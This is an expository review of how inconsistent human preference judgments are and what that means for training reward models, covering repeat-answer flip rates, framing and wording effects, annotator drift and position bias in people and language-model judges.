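The cost is the number of terms. Four fixed items need 32 of them, and twenty need more than 10 million. Most chatbot replies are also new, so terms tied to particular items would be useless for the next prompt. Tomlinson and Benson instead describe each item by a list of features, x, and let the weight on each feature depend on the average features of the set, x̄:

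score = (θ + Mx̄) · x

Here θ holds the ordinary weights and the matrix M holds the changes the set makes to them. With 10 features, adding M increases the number of parameters from 10 to 110. With 4,096, a plausible number for a language model's internal features, it increases the number from 4,096 to about 16.8 million. The data must also include more sets than there are features, and the averages of these sets must differ in enough ways to separate the effects.

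Tomlinson and Benson found significant context effects in four of seven datasets on choices such as sushi, cars and hotels, and in all 13 datasets on new connections in social networks. The gains in prediction were often small. For 276,593 hotel bookings, they ranked the options by predicted probability, with 0 for the top of the list and 1 for the bottom. The hotel that people booked had an average position of 0.386 under the ordinary model and 0.380 with context effects. A model that allowed for groups with different tastes did better, at 0.320, although the context model had a better likelihood than that model. For sushi, the context effects were significant but didn't improve prediction.

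DeepHalo is a neural network that can limit how many of the other options interact at once. On new data about how people travelled to shops around San Francisco, it typically gave the chosen option a probability of 21.7%, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary model and 20.8% for a model with only the first sum. Adding terms beyond the second sum barely improved the fit, so data on larger combinations may not be worth collecting.

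These gains don't prove that the set of options changed anyone's preference. A traveller who already wants a luxury hotel searches for one, sees expensive hotels and books one, and a model may fit this as an effect of the list. Similarly, a user who asks for detail already wants a long reply and gets several to choose from. Randomly varying which replies appear together for the same prompt would show whether the set itself affects the choice.

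A developer who fits such a model must still decide which score to use in training the language model. Most users see a single reply, but showing people only one reply produces no choice data. To estimate the value of a reply on its own, the developer must therefore assume how its score would change without other replies beside it.

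## Asking the same person the same question again

Some of the students in the decoy experiment by Huber and colleagues would probably have changed their choices even without a decoy. To find out how much people's answers vary on their own, researchers have to ask the same person the same question more than once.

### Two measures of inconsistency

The flip rate compares two answers to the same query. Researchers also use response stability, which is the share of a person's answers to a repeated query that match their most frequent answer. Someone who picks A 8 times out of 10 has a response stability of 80%.

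It is easy to assume that 80% stability means a 20% flip rate, but the flip rate is higher. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability q, independently each time. Two answers differ if the first is the usual one and the second isn't, or the other way round, so

flip rate = 2q(1 − q)

A person who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time gives different answers when asked twice 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. This rises to 32% for someone who departs 20% of the time, and to 50% for someone who answers by tossing a coin.

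For a group, the conversion also depends on how much its members differ. If m is the average stability and s its standard deviation across people, then

flip rate = 2[m(1 − m) − s²]

If everyone gives their usual answer to a two-option question 90% of the time (90% stability), 18% of people will change their answer when asked again (the flip rate). If 80% of people always give the same answer and the other 20% pick at random, the average stability is still 90%, but the flip rate is only 10%.

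Response stability also depends on how many times researchers ask the question. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will usually give one answer more often than the other by chance, so they appear 62% stable on average after ten askings and 66% stable after six. The flip rate doesn't have this bias.

### Ten sessions of choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated every time. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. They randomly swapped the patients' sides and changed the order of their features, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

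In one of the divisive comparisons in Study Two, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. This comparison is in the second row of the table. The values in the last column come from applying the group formula to the published averages and standard deviations.

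| Comparison in Study Two | Split between the patients | Average response stability | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive 1 | 63/37 | 85.8% | 20% |
| Divisive 2 | 53/47 | 86.4% | 19% |
| Divisive 3 | 72/28 | 87.9% | 17% |
| Three easy comparisons | at least 99/1 | 99.0–99.6% | 1–2% |

On each divisive comparison, between a quarter and two-fifths of the participants gave the same answer every time, while a few split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent on all six. In the smaller Study One, only one comparison truly divided people, and its average stability was 89.7%. The paper's abstract gives an instability of around 10–18% for controversial cases, though the averages in its tables imply 10–14%. Both ranges measure departures from a person's usual answer, so the flip rates are higher.

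Misclicks probably explain little of this instability. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste doesn't explain it either. Answers to repeated comparisons were 93.1% stable overall and 92.1% stable when they took at least nine seconds. On the divisive comparisons, people spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

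How strongly each participant favored one patient over the other was a better predictor of stability. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, with a weight for each patient feature, and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the divisive comparisons, participants with larger gaps gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

Bradley-Terry predicts this pattern, but the pattern makes data collection harder. If p is the probability of choosing A, one answer carries p(1 − p) of information about the score gap, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90/10 split. Close comparisons are therefore the most useful for working out how someone weighs the features, but they are also the ones that person is most likely to answer differently if asked again.

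Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices from each session and used it to predict every possible comparison. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of comparisons, while models of different people did so for 73.4%. Some disagreement is inevitable because each model learned from only 60 choices. When the researchers instead generated the choices from a fixed rule, models from different sessions made the same prediction 88.6% of the time.

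Boerstler and colleagues interpret the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people changed how they made decisions. This is weak evidence, because the fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same comparison. A person whose chance of choosing A stayed at 86% throughout would also produce models that agree less than the rule's models do.

Many participants also dropped out. Of the 82 people who joined Study Two, 52 gave the 300 answers needed for the analysis and 29 answered everything. In Study One, 19 of 30 gave enough answers. The researchers excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. People who return for many sessions may be more careful than average, so the figures could understate instability in the wider population. But few annotators have to make 600 nearly identical decisions, and boredom could have made these participants less consistent than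 usual.

### A larger study over five sessions

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with more people. The study had five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, and the same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

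The six comparisons varied in how many trade-offs they involved. In the two easiest, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In one of the two middle comparisons, patient A has no children, doesn't drink and is obese. Patient B has three children and two past convictions for violent crime, has one drink a day and is of normal weight. The patients are otherwise identical. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

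On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when there were more trade-offs. The upper figure is closer to random answering than it looks, because people who attended three sessions answered each comparison six times, and someone answering at random six times would depart from their most frequent answer 34% of the time on average.

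People also changed their answers more often when a comparison was a close call according to their own fitted weights, and when their choices depended on many features. The method may explain part of the link with close calls. A person who clicks at random answers inconsistently and also gets fitted weights near zero, which makes every comparison look like a close call.

Like the earlier study, this one fitted a model to each session. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which fixed probabilities alone would not produce. But the rank correlation between agreement and elapsed time was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the variation.

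Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both response stability and the stability of their fitted models. 147 people were stable on both measures, and 153 were unstable on both. They trained a neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points.

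Some of that difference is unavoidable because each prediction is scored against a single answer. People who answer less consistently produce more errors even when the model's probabilities for them are exactly right.

For the unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the more questions the person had answered since that session. For models trained on the second session, the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. This is the study's best evidence that preferences drifted, but the same trend would appear if people's answers had become more random. Training a model on the last session and testing it on earlier ones could separate the two explanations. Its errors would increase toward the first session if preferences had drifted, and decrease if answers had become more random over time.

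The study also reports that the unstable group's feature weights changed strongly over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift". Model shift is a running total of squared changes, so it can only go up, and random error in each session's weights adds to it. The correlation therefore cannot show that people were adopting new priorities.

Neither kidney study followed people for longer than a couple of weeks, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might answer more consistently, or might waver over different features. The patients being compared swapped sides of the screen when a question was repeated, so any habit of favouring one side also counts as instability.

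### The same chatbot replies after three days

The closest equivalent for chatbot replies is a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer replies that use stored information about them. Participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT and compared two new replies to each. One reply used personal details, such as the participant's job or recent activities, and the other did not. The five answer options ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

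Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The table shows how often they preferred the same reply as before, whether slightly or strongly. The 95% intervals treat the comparisons as independent.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
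| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The true uncertainty is larger, because only ten people supplied the 75 comparisons and one erratic participant could shift the rate by several points. Strong preferences seem more repeatable than slight ones, as one would expect, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six if strength had no effect. The results for slight preferences are consistent with people choosing at random, but also with slight preferences being as stable as strong ones. The research team nevertheless used this result to exclude slight preferences when testing its reward model.

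The test is also strict, because it requires the participant to prefer the same reply again. A participant who first called A slightly better and later answered "about the same" counts as inconsistent, although they never preferred B. The 32% of comparisons that failed the test therefore include ties as well as reversals.

### The highest accuracy a model could reach

If people don't always agree with themselves, no model can predict every answer they give. The repeat rate shows roughly where the limit lies. Suppose there are only two answers, and each is an independent draw in which the person picks their usual reply with probability p. The chance that two answers match is

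a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1))

With a = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.80. A model that always predicts the usual reply will be right 80% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible. For the strong preferences, with a repeat rate of 73.9%, the limit is 85%.

The limit is higher than the repeat rate because randomness in both of a person's answers lowers the repeat rate, while a model that has learned the usual answer is affected by the randomness in only one.

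The calculation assumes the same p for every person and pair. If p varies, a repeat rate of 68% still means that a model can predict at most 80% of answers, but the actual limit may be lower. In the extreme case, people are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They then repeat their answer 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the time, and a model can also predict only 68% of answers. So the limit lies between the repeat rate a and the value of p that the formula gives.

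The main result of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is that its reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it hadn't trained on, which the paper describes as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. The repeat rate would be the highest accuracy a model could reach only if people were either certain of their answer or choosing at random. Under other mixtures of certainty, the limit could be as high as 85%, which would leave the model up to 12 points short.

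Sampling error alone gives the 80% limit a range of 68% to 87%, calculated from the ends of the 57–77% interval. Ties in the second round would raise the limit. If 15% of the second answers were ties, people who picked a side again would have matched their first choice 80% of the time, and the limit for those answers would be 89%.

Memory has the opposite effect, because someone who remembers what they clicked on Monday may click it again on Thursday to be consistent. Three days is a short gap, and the participants were reading replies to their own questions, which are easier to remember than a stranger's. If they repeated a remembered answer on 20% of the pairs, the match rate on the remaining pairs would be 60%, and the limit for fresh answers would drop from 80% to 72%. A longer gap reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds, in which case the two answers no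 longer come from the same p.

### Political opinions and film ratings

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used opinion surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65% of people took the same side in successive surveys, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is close to the 68% for chatbot replies, although the surveys were two years apart instead of three days.

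Converse used the third interview to test whether people had changed their minds in the two years between interviews. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the four-year correlation should have been lower. For example, drift that reduced the correlation to 0.3 after two years should reduce it to about 0.09 after four.

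Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on this question, while the rest had none and answered more or less at random. These answers are now called non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions would produce the same pattern. A person with a settled view may still be unsure whether "leave it to private business" describes it, and may decide differently in each interview. After Achen estimated and removed this error, the underlying opinions looked highly stable. Both explanations imply a similar limit on predicting single answers, but a clearer question would help only people who have a settled view.

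Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, learn from ratings that people don't always repeat when asked again. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had 118 people rate 100 films on three occasions. The root mean square difference between two ratings of the same film by the same person was 0.56 to 0.82 stars on a five-star scale, depending on the comparison. If each rating is a fixed opinion plus independent error, the typical error in a single rating is this difference divided by √2, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Even a system that predicted each person's fixed opinion exactly would typically miss their next rating by that much.

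### Random variation, fatigue, learning and changes of mind

Researchers who label text for training language models have mostly compared annotators with each other. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and found that researchers rarely report how consistently each annotator answers when asked the same question again. Those who do can often work out why answers change, because different causes produce different patterns.

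| Cause | What to look for in repeated answers |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Changes in both directions balance, and answers far apart in time differ no more than answers close together |
| Fatigue | Consistency falls during a session and recovers after a break, while answers become quicker and more often follow a default such as the left-hand reply |
| Learning | Later repeats match each other better than earlier ones, and annotators learning the same standard also agree more with each other |
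| Change of mind | The answer switches and stays switched, so answers further apart in time differ more |

Response stability alone can't separate these causes because it ignores the order of the answers. Suppose two people each choose A five times and B five times over ten sessions. Both are 50% stable, but the first chose A in the first five sessions and B in the last five, while the second went back and forth. Only two of the 252 ways to arrange five As and five Bs contain a single switch. Someone who answered at random and gave five of each would produce such a sequence less than 1% of the time, so the first person has probably changed their mind.

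A passing mood would make a person's answers match within a session and differ between sessions without any trend. The larger kidney study and Study Two of the earlier one showed each repeated comparison twice per session, so their data could be used to check for this pattern. However, people are more likely to remember an answer from ten minutes ago than one from an earlier session, and this would also make answers within a session more alike.

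*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how to distinguish noise from a shift in standards. Two annotators labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, including whether each was annoying, and unknowingly labelled 80 of them twice. The first gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, a near-even balance, as random variation would produce. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away, too few to show whether the standard had shifted. But the overall rates suggest that the second annotator applied a different standard on a different day. For one group of recent papers, that annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, although the phrases came in random order and the rate was flat within each batch.

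Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) found evidence of learning in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. They had 25 people label attempts at social influence in 30 dialogues, then in about 175 others, then in the original 30 again. Average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, which could reflect either practice or less effort. The experts' answers suggest practice, because the average number of possible consequences they listed for giving in to the influence rose from 2.28 to 3.27, and tired annotators would be expected to write less. The non-experts' average barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.51.

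However, agreement between annotators on the type of influence hardly improved, rising from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each person's agreement with their own earlier labels was also modest, at 0.442. The annotators may have become more thorough without moving towards a common standard. They also attended a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, so practice alone may not explain the changes.

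In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later rescored them. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with either annotator's own first scores. The annotators seem to have learned the same standard, though part of the improvement in agreement may be a statistical artefact. The set included texts on which their first scores had differed by more than 50 points, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement even if nobody has learned anything.

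Changes can also be systematic without fitting any of these patterns neatly. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared how an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments on occasions months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels, which followed a similar sequence starting one step earlier or later. A flip rate would count nearly every shifted label as a change, even though the expert's idea of how the story unfolds had stayed much the same.

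How consistently people can answer depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one specialist marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases recur. The specialist gave matching phrases the same analysis more than 99% of the time, though weeks or months had passed between them. Grammar has rules that an annotator can look up, and stock phrases are the easiest case. Preferences between chatbot replies have no such rules, so developers should not expect similar figures even from careful annotators.

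How stable repeated ratings look also depends on how agreement is measured. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two model replies on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. This is good evidence of stability, but weaker than it sounds, because two random ratings on such a scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

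Fatigue and learning are the hardest causes to separate. In the larger kidney study, people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Both explanations predict faster and more consistent answers. Researchers could bring people back after a month's rest and see whether they rely on the neglected features again. They could also show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask what had changed, since the choices alone don't record their reasons.

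## Changing the wording, order or setting of the question

An annotator may change her answer when a developer rewords "Which reply is more helpful?" as "Which reply helps the user more?" But people also change many answers when the wording stays the same, as the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, so only changes beyond that baseline count as an effect of the wording.

Wording can have such an effect by moving attention from one feature to another. Take the user who has lost her job, and say that reply A is two points more informative than B, while B is two points more comforting than A. If an annotator gives information a weight of wI and comfort a weight of wC, then

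rA − rB = 2wI − 2wC

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.4 and A gets 60% of the votes. If naming the user draws attention to how she feels and the weights swap, A gets 40%, even though the replies are the same. Rewording the question can also change how an annotator reads the criterion. For example, they might take "harmful" to include insults but "dangerous" to mean only a risk of injury. When two replies are nearly equal, their positions on the screen can determine which one the annotator picks.

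### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed how much the form of a question can matter. They gave 173 students six pairs of bets, each with one bet offering a likely small win and one offering an unlikely large win. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

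The 173 students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. By contrast, 144 students never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet. Random inconsistency would have produced many reversals in that direction too.

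Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people choosing between bets look mostly at the odds, while people setting a price start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. The bets also appeared in pairs for choosing and alone for pricing, so some of the effect may come from joint versus separate evaluation. Either way, a reward model trained on the choices would score the safer bet higher, one trained on the prices would score the long shot higher, and more data of the same kind would not remove the disagreement.

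In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often have no complete ranking of the options and form a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Rewording alone can change that preference. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in response to a disease expected to kill 600 people. The certain outcome was chosen by 72% when it was described as 200 people being saved, but by 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. A Bradley-Terry model would score the certain outcome 0.94 above the gamble from the first version and 1.27 below it from the second.

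### Four kinds of answer in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data for language models have the same problem. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds that need different treatment. The table gives an example of each from PRISM, with the scores out of 100 that one annotator gave the same reply on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | Reply being scored | Scores | Suggested treatment |
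|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An offer of help in response to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, here not yet settled | Agreement that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

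A rater could reasonably find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next, but would have no obvious reason to score a polite greeting at both ends of the scale.

To see how common such differences are, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's numerical representations of text to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%), a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

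Both percentages include answers that may have been sensible. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt. The rest had different replies, which may have deserved different scores. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold found a PRISM rate of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs. This count is so much larger that the check probably pairs different models' replies to one prompt. The claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs fits the larger count better than the smaller one.

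In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different ratings for four of these. In one of the four, for example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about teenagers. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings differed in the expected direction. A stricter count gives 78 pairs, or 11.6% of the 673. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

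Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 PRISM cases, in which prompt, reply and model were all identical, into the four kinds of answer. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. Every case had a score difference of at least 15 points, so the 57% share of non-attitudes applies to large disagreements, not to answers in general, as they acknowledge. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine such a preference, so the strong link between content and category is partly circular.

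### One reactor, two wordings

The test of wording uses the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent. The table shows the average harm rating for each version and how often one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Topic | First wording | Second wording | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
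| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. One annotator rated the first version 100 and the second 0. For the app, individual ratings moved a lot but the averages barely did, which is what ordinary inconsistency would produce. No one rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no measure of that inconsistency to subtract. The Goldman Sachs questions seemed harmless to nearly everyone, which left little room for wording to change the ratings.

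The prompts are also similar rather than identical in meaning. One version of the app question specifies that the researcher looks for weaknesses "without exploiting them". In another pair, about self-injury, the study treats a comparable reassurance as a real reason for a lower harm rating. A follow-up survey of 15 people used two pairs of prompts and found a significant shift for one pair. Its reported average shift of 17.7 points is hard to reconcile with its finding that only about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more.

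### Strict annotators and consistent ones

The study also uses an inconsistency ratio, which requires no repeated questions. The ratio divides the variance of one person's ratings within a theme, such as child harm, by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. Annotators with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above the median. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated majority verdicts from five annotators at a time, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

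But a low ratio can come from strictness. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about child safety 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second has the larger variance within the theme, but she may be carefully separating a worried parent's question from a predator's. The first has little room to vary near the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's overall variance only partly corrects this, because the first annotator's low ratings for harmless prompts outside the theme increase his overall variance and make his ratio smaller still.

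Strictness could therefore explain much of the 13-point difference. Keeping only the low-ratio half would then make the verdicts harsher even if everyone were equally reliable. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the low-ratio half judged, but 11 also flipped when only the high-ratio half did. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in the ratio as differences between people, which would make sense if the ratio partly reflects how mixed a theme's prompts are.

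### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to one objection that existing statistical models can account for inconsistency by giving each annotator and item its own error term. They reply that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, because a non-attitude holds no information about values, whereas a constructed preference holds some if the wording stays fixed. They also argue that inconsistency tends towards leniency, which a model of symmetric errors would miss. The first reply is persuasive, but the second depends on the doubtful ratio.

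Random errors cancel out in large datasets, but if a wording pushes everyone's answers the same way, collecting more answers with that wording won't remove the bias. This is a reply to another objection, that RLHF already works and that errors cancel out with enough data. The study found such a bias for one pair of prompts, so the evidence for how often the problem matters is weaker than the argument itself.

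The paper argues that inattention alone does not explain annotators' inconsistency, which persists among those who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. However, someone can pass a check and still score the next greeting without thinking. The paper also accepts that different mental processes can produce the same pattern of scores.

Repeating questions adds to the cost of collecting data, but the paper argues that even a small set of repeated items is informative. Human judgments still shape safety training and evaluation, even if developers come to rely less on human feedback, for example by training on tasks whose answers a computer can verify. The paper does not settle how widespread these problems are or whether removing inconsistent answers produces better reward models.

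### Changing what people use to answer

In most preference data, nobody knows what an annotator really values, so it is hard to tell which wording gives the better answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by assigning participants their values. Participants learned a delivery game in which each move used fuel, each coin earned one point, reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. They then compared pairs of short paths.

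People can judge such paths in two ways. The "score so far" rule adds up the points earned along the path. Most RLHF methods assume this rule for clips like those of Christiano and colleagues. The "best possible final score" rule also counts what the vehicle could still earn. A path that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination may therefore win under the first rule but lose under the second.

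The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in turn. One experiment displayed each path's value under the rule, without telling people to use it. Another taught people the rule, with practice and feedback. A third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The table shows the share of answers that matched the target rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

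| What changed | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the true value of each item had a large effect in both directions, but a developer who could do that wouldn't need annotators. Changing the wording moved answers about 10 points towards the first rule and had no clear effect for the second, which people already tended to follow. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to favour one rule significantly moved answers towards a different one, so developers can't assume that a new wording will have the effect they intended.

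The information experiment had about 40 people per group, but the training experiments had ten per group and the main wording experiment nine. The analysis of the wording experiment treats about 440 answers from each group as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. Many recruits failed the comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the first training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 recruits from two groups but only 1 of 11 from the third, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

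Training also changed the question. People taught the score-so-far rule had to say "which path has the highest score so far", which tests whether they can apply the rule rather than what they prefer. They rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those taught the other rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such methods change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. In the game, where they could check the results, reward models trained on the influenced answers usually led to better driving. The group taught the score-so-far rule in the original game was an exception, even though it followed the rule closely. Chatbot replies have no known score to check against, so a developer who trains annotators to follow a rule may collect answers that reflect only that rule.

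### The left-hand and the right-hand reply

A preference for one side of the screen is easier to describe mathematically. Let d be the true gap rA − rB and b the advantage of being on the left. Then

P(A when A is on the left) = σ(d + b)

P(A when A is on the right) = σ(d − b)

The same position bias matters far more when the two replies are close in quality. With b = 0.5 and two equally good replies, A gets 62% of the votes when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right. If A leads by 3 in quality, it gets 97% on the left and 92% on the right.

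Randomising the sides keeps position from favouring either reply overall, but the learned gap is still smaller than the true one. If the true gap d is 1 and the position bias b is 0.5, A wins 72% of votes across both positions, and a reward model learns a gap of 0.94. If b is 2, the learned gap is only 0.45. A developer who records the sides can recover the true gap by averaging the log-odds from the two orders, because b then cancels.

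Swapping the sides once for each person is a poor way to detect the bias. If the two replies were equally good and the bias were b = 0.5, people would change their answer 53% of the time after a swap and 47% of the time on an exact repeat. Comparing how often A wins in each position shows the effect much more clearly.

In a classic study of position effects in people, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). The shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice.

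There is much less evidence from chatbot comparisons. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second of two randomly ordered replies almost exactly 50% of the time. If people saw the replies in that order, this would suggest they had no shared preference for either position. But if the researchers shuffled the replies after the vote, the figure would be close to 50% whichever position people favoured. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, also recorded which option people chose, but it warns that the correct answer was usually the second one. For now, the better guide is probably the translation experiment described earlier, in which position had very little effect on scores.

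When a language model supplies the labels, order effects are easier to measure and often large. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first reply on average and kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. The direction varies between models. In *PerSo*, 12 of 15 models chose the first option 45% to 58% of the time, while the other three favoured the second, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. Moving the correct reply from first to second place in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) raised agreement with human labels from 63.0% to 69.3%, so a fixed order can make a model look like a better or worse annotator than it is. *AudioJudge* (2025) found more position bias when two speech clips were closer in quality, as the formula predicts. For translations, *FiRE* (2026) concludes that order sensitivity doesn't fully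 explain why models agree less with people on hard cases. The effect was smaller when a model ranked five replies in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where a reply's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position.

### Deadlines, long sessions and the purpose of the task

Time pressure can change which features people consider. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1988), people chose among gambles with and without a time limit. With the limit, they worked faster and looked at a narrower part of the information. An annotator with 30 seconds to compare two long replies might similarly judge them by their openings, length or layout. The resulting preferences could be quite consistent, since those features are the same every time, but they would be poor evidence about the quality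 of the unread parts.

Long sessions could have a similar effect if annotators' standards shift together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts, but has not measured, that people come to prefer unconditionally validating replies after longer exposure to the material. Suppose this preference adds 0.1 to the score gap per hour. After four hours, an even split becomes 60/40 in favour of the validating reply. Hiring more annotators for equally long sessions wouldn't help, because they would all drift the same way. Showing the same pairs to some annotators early in the session and to others late would test the prediction.

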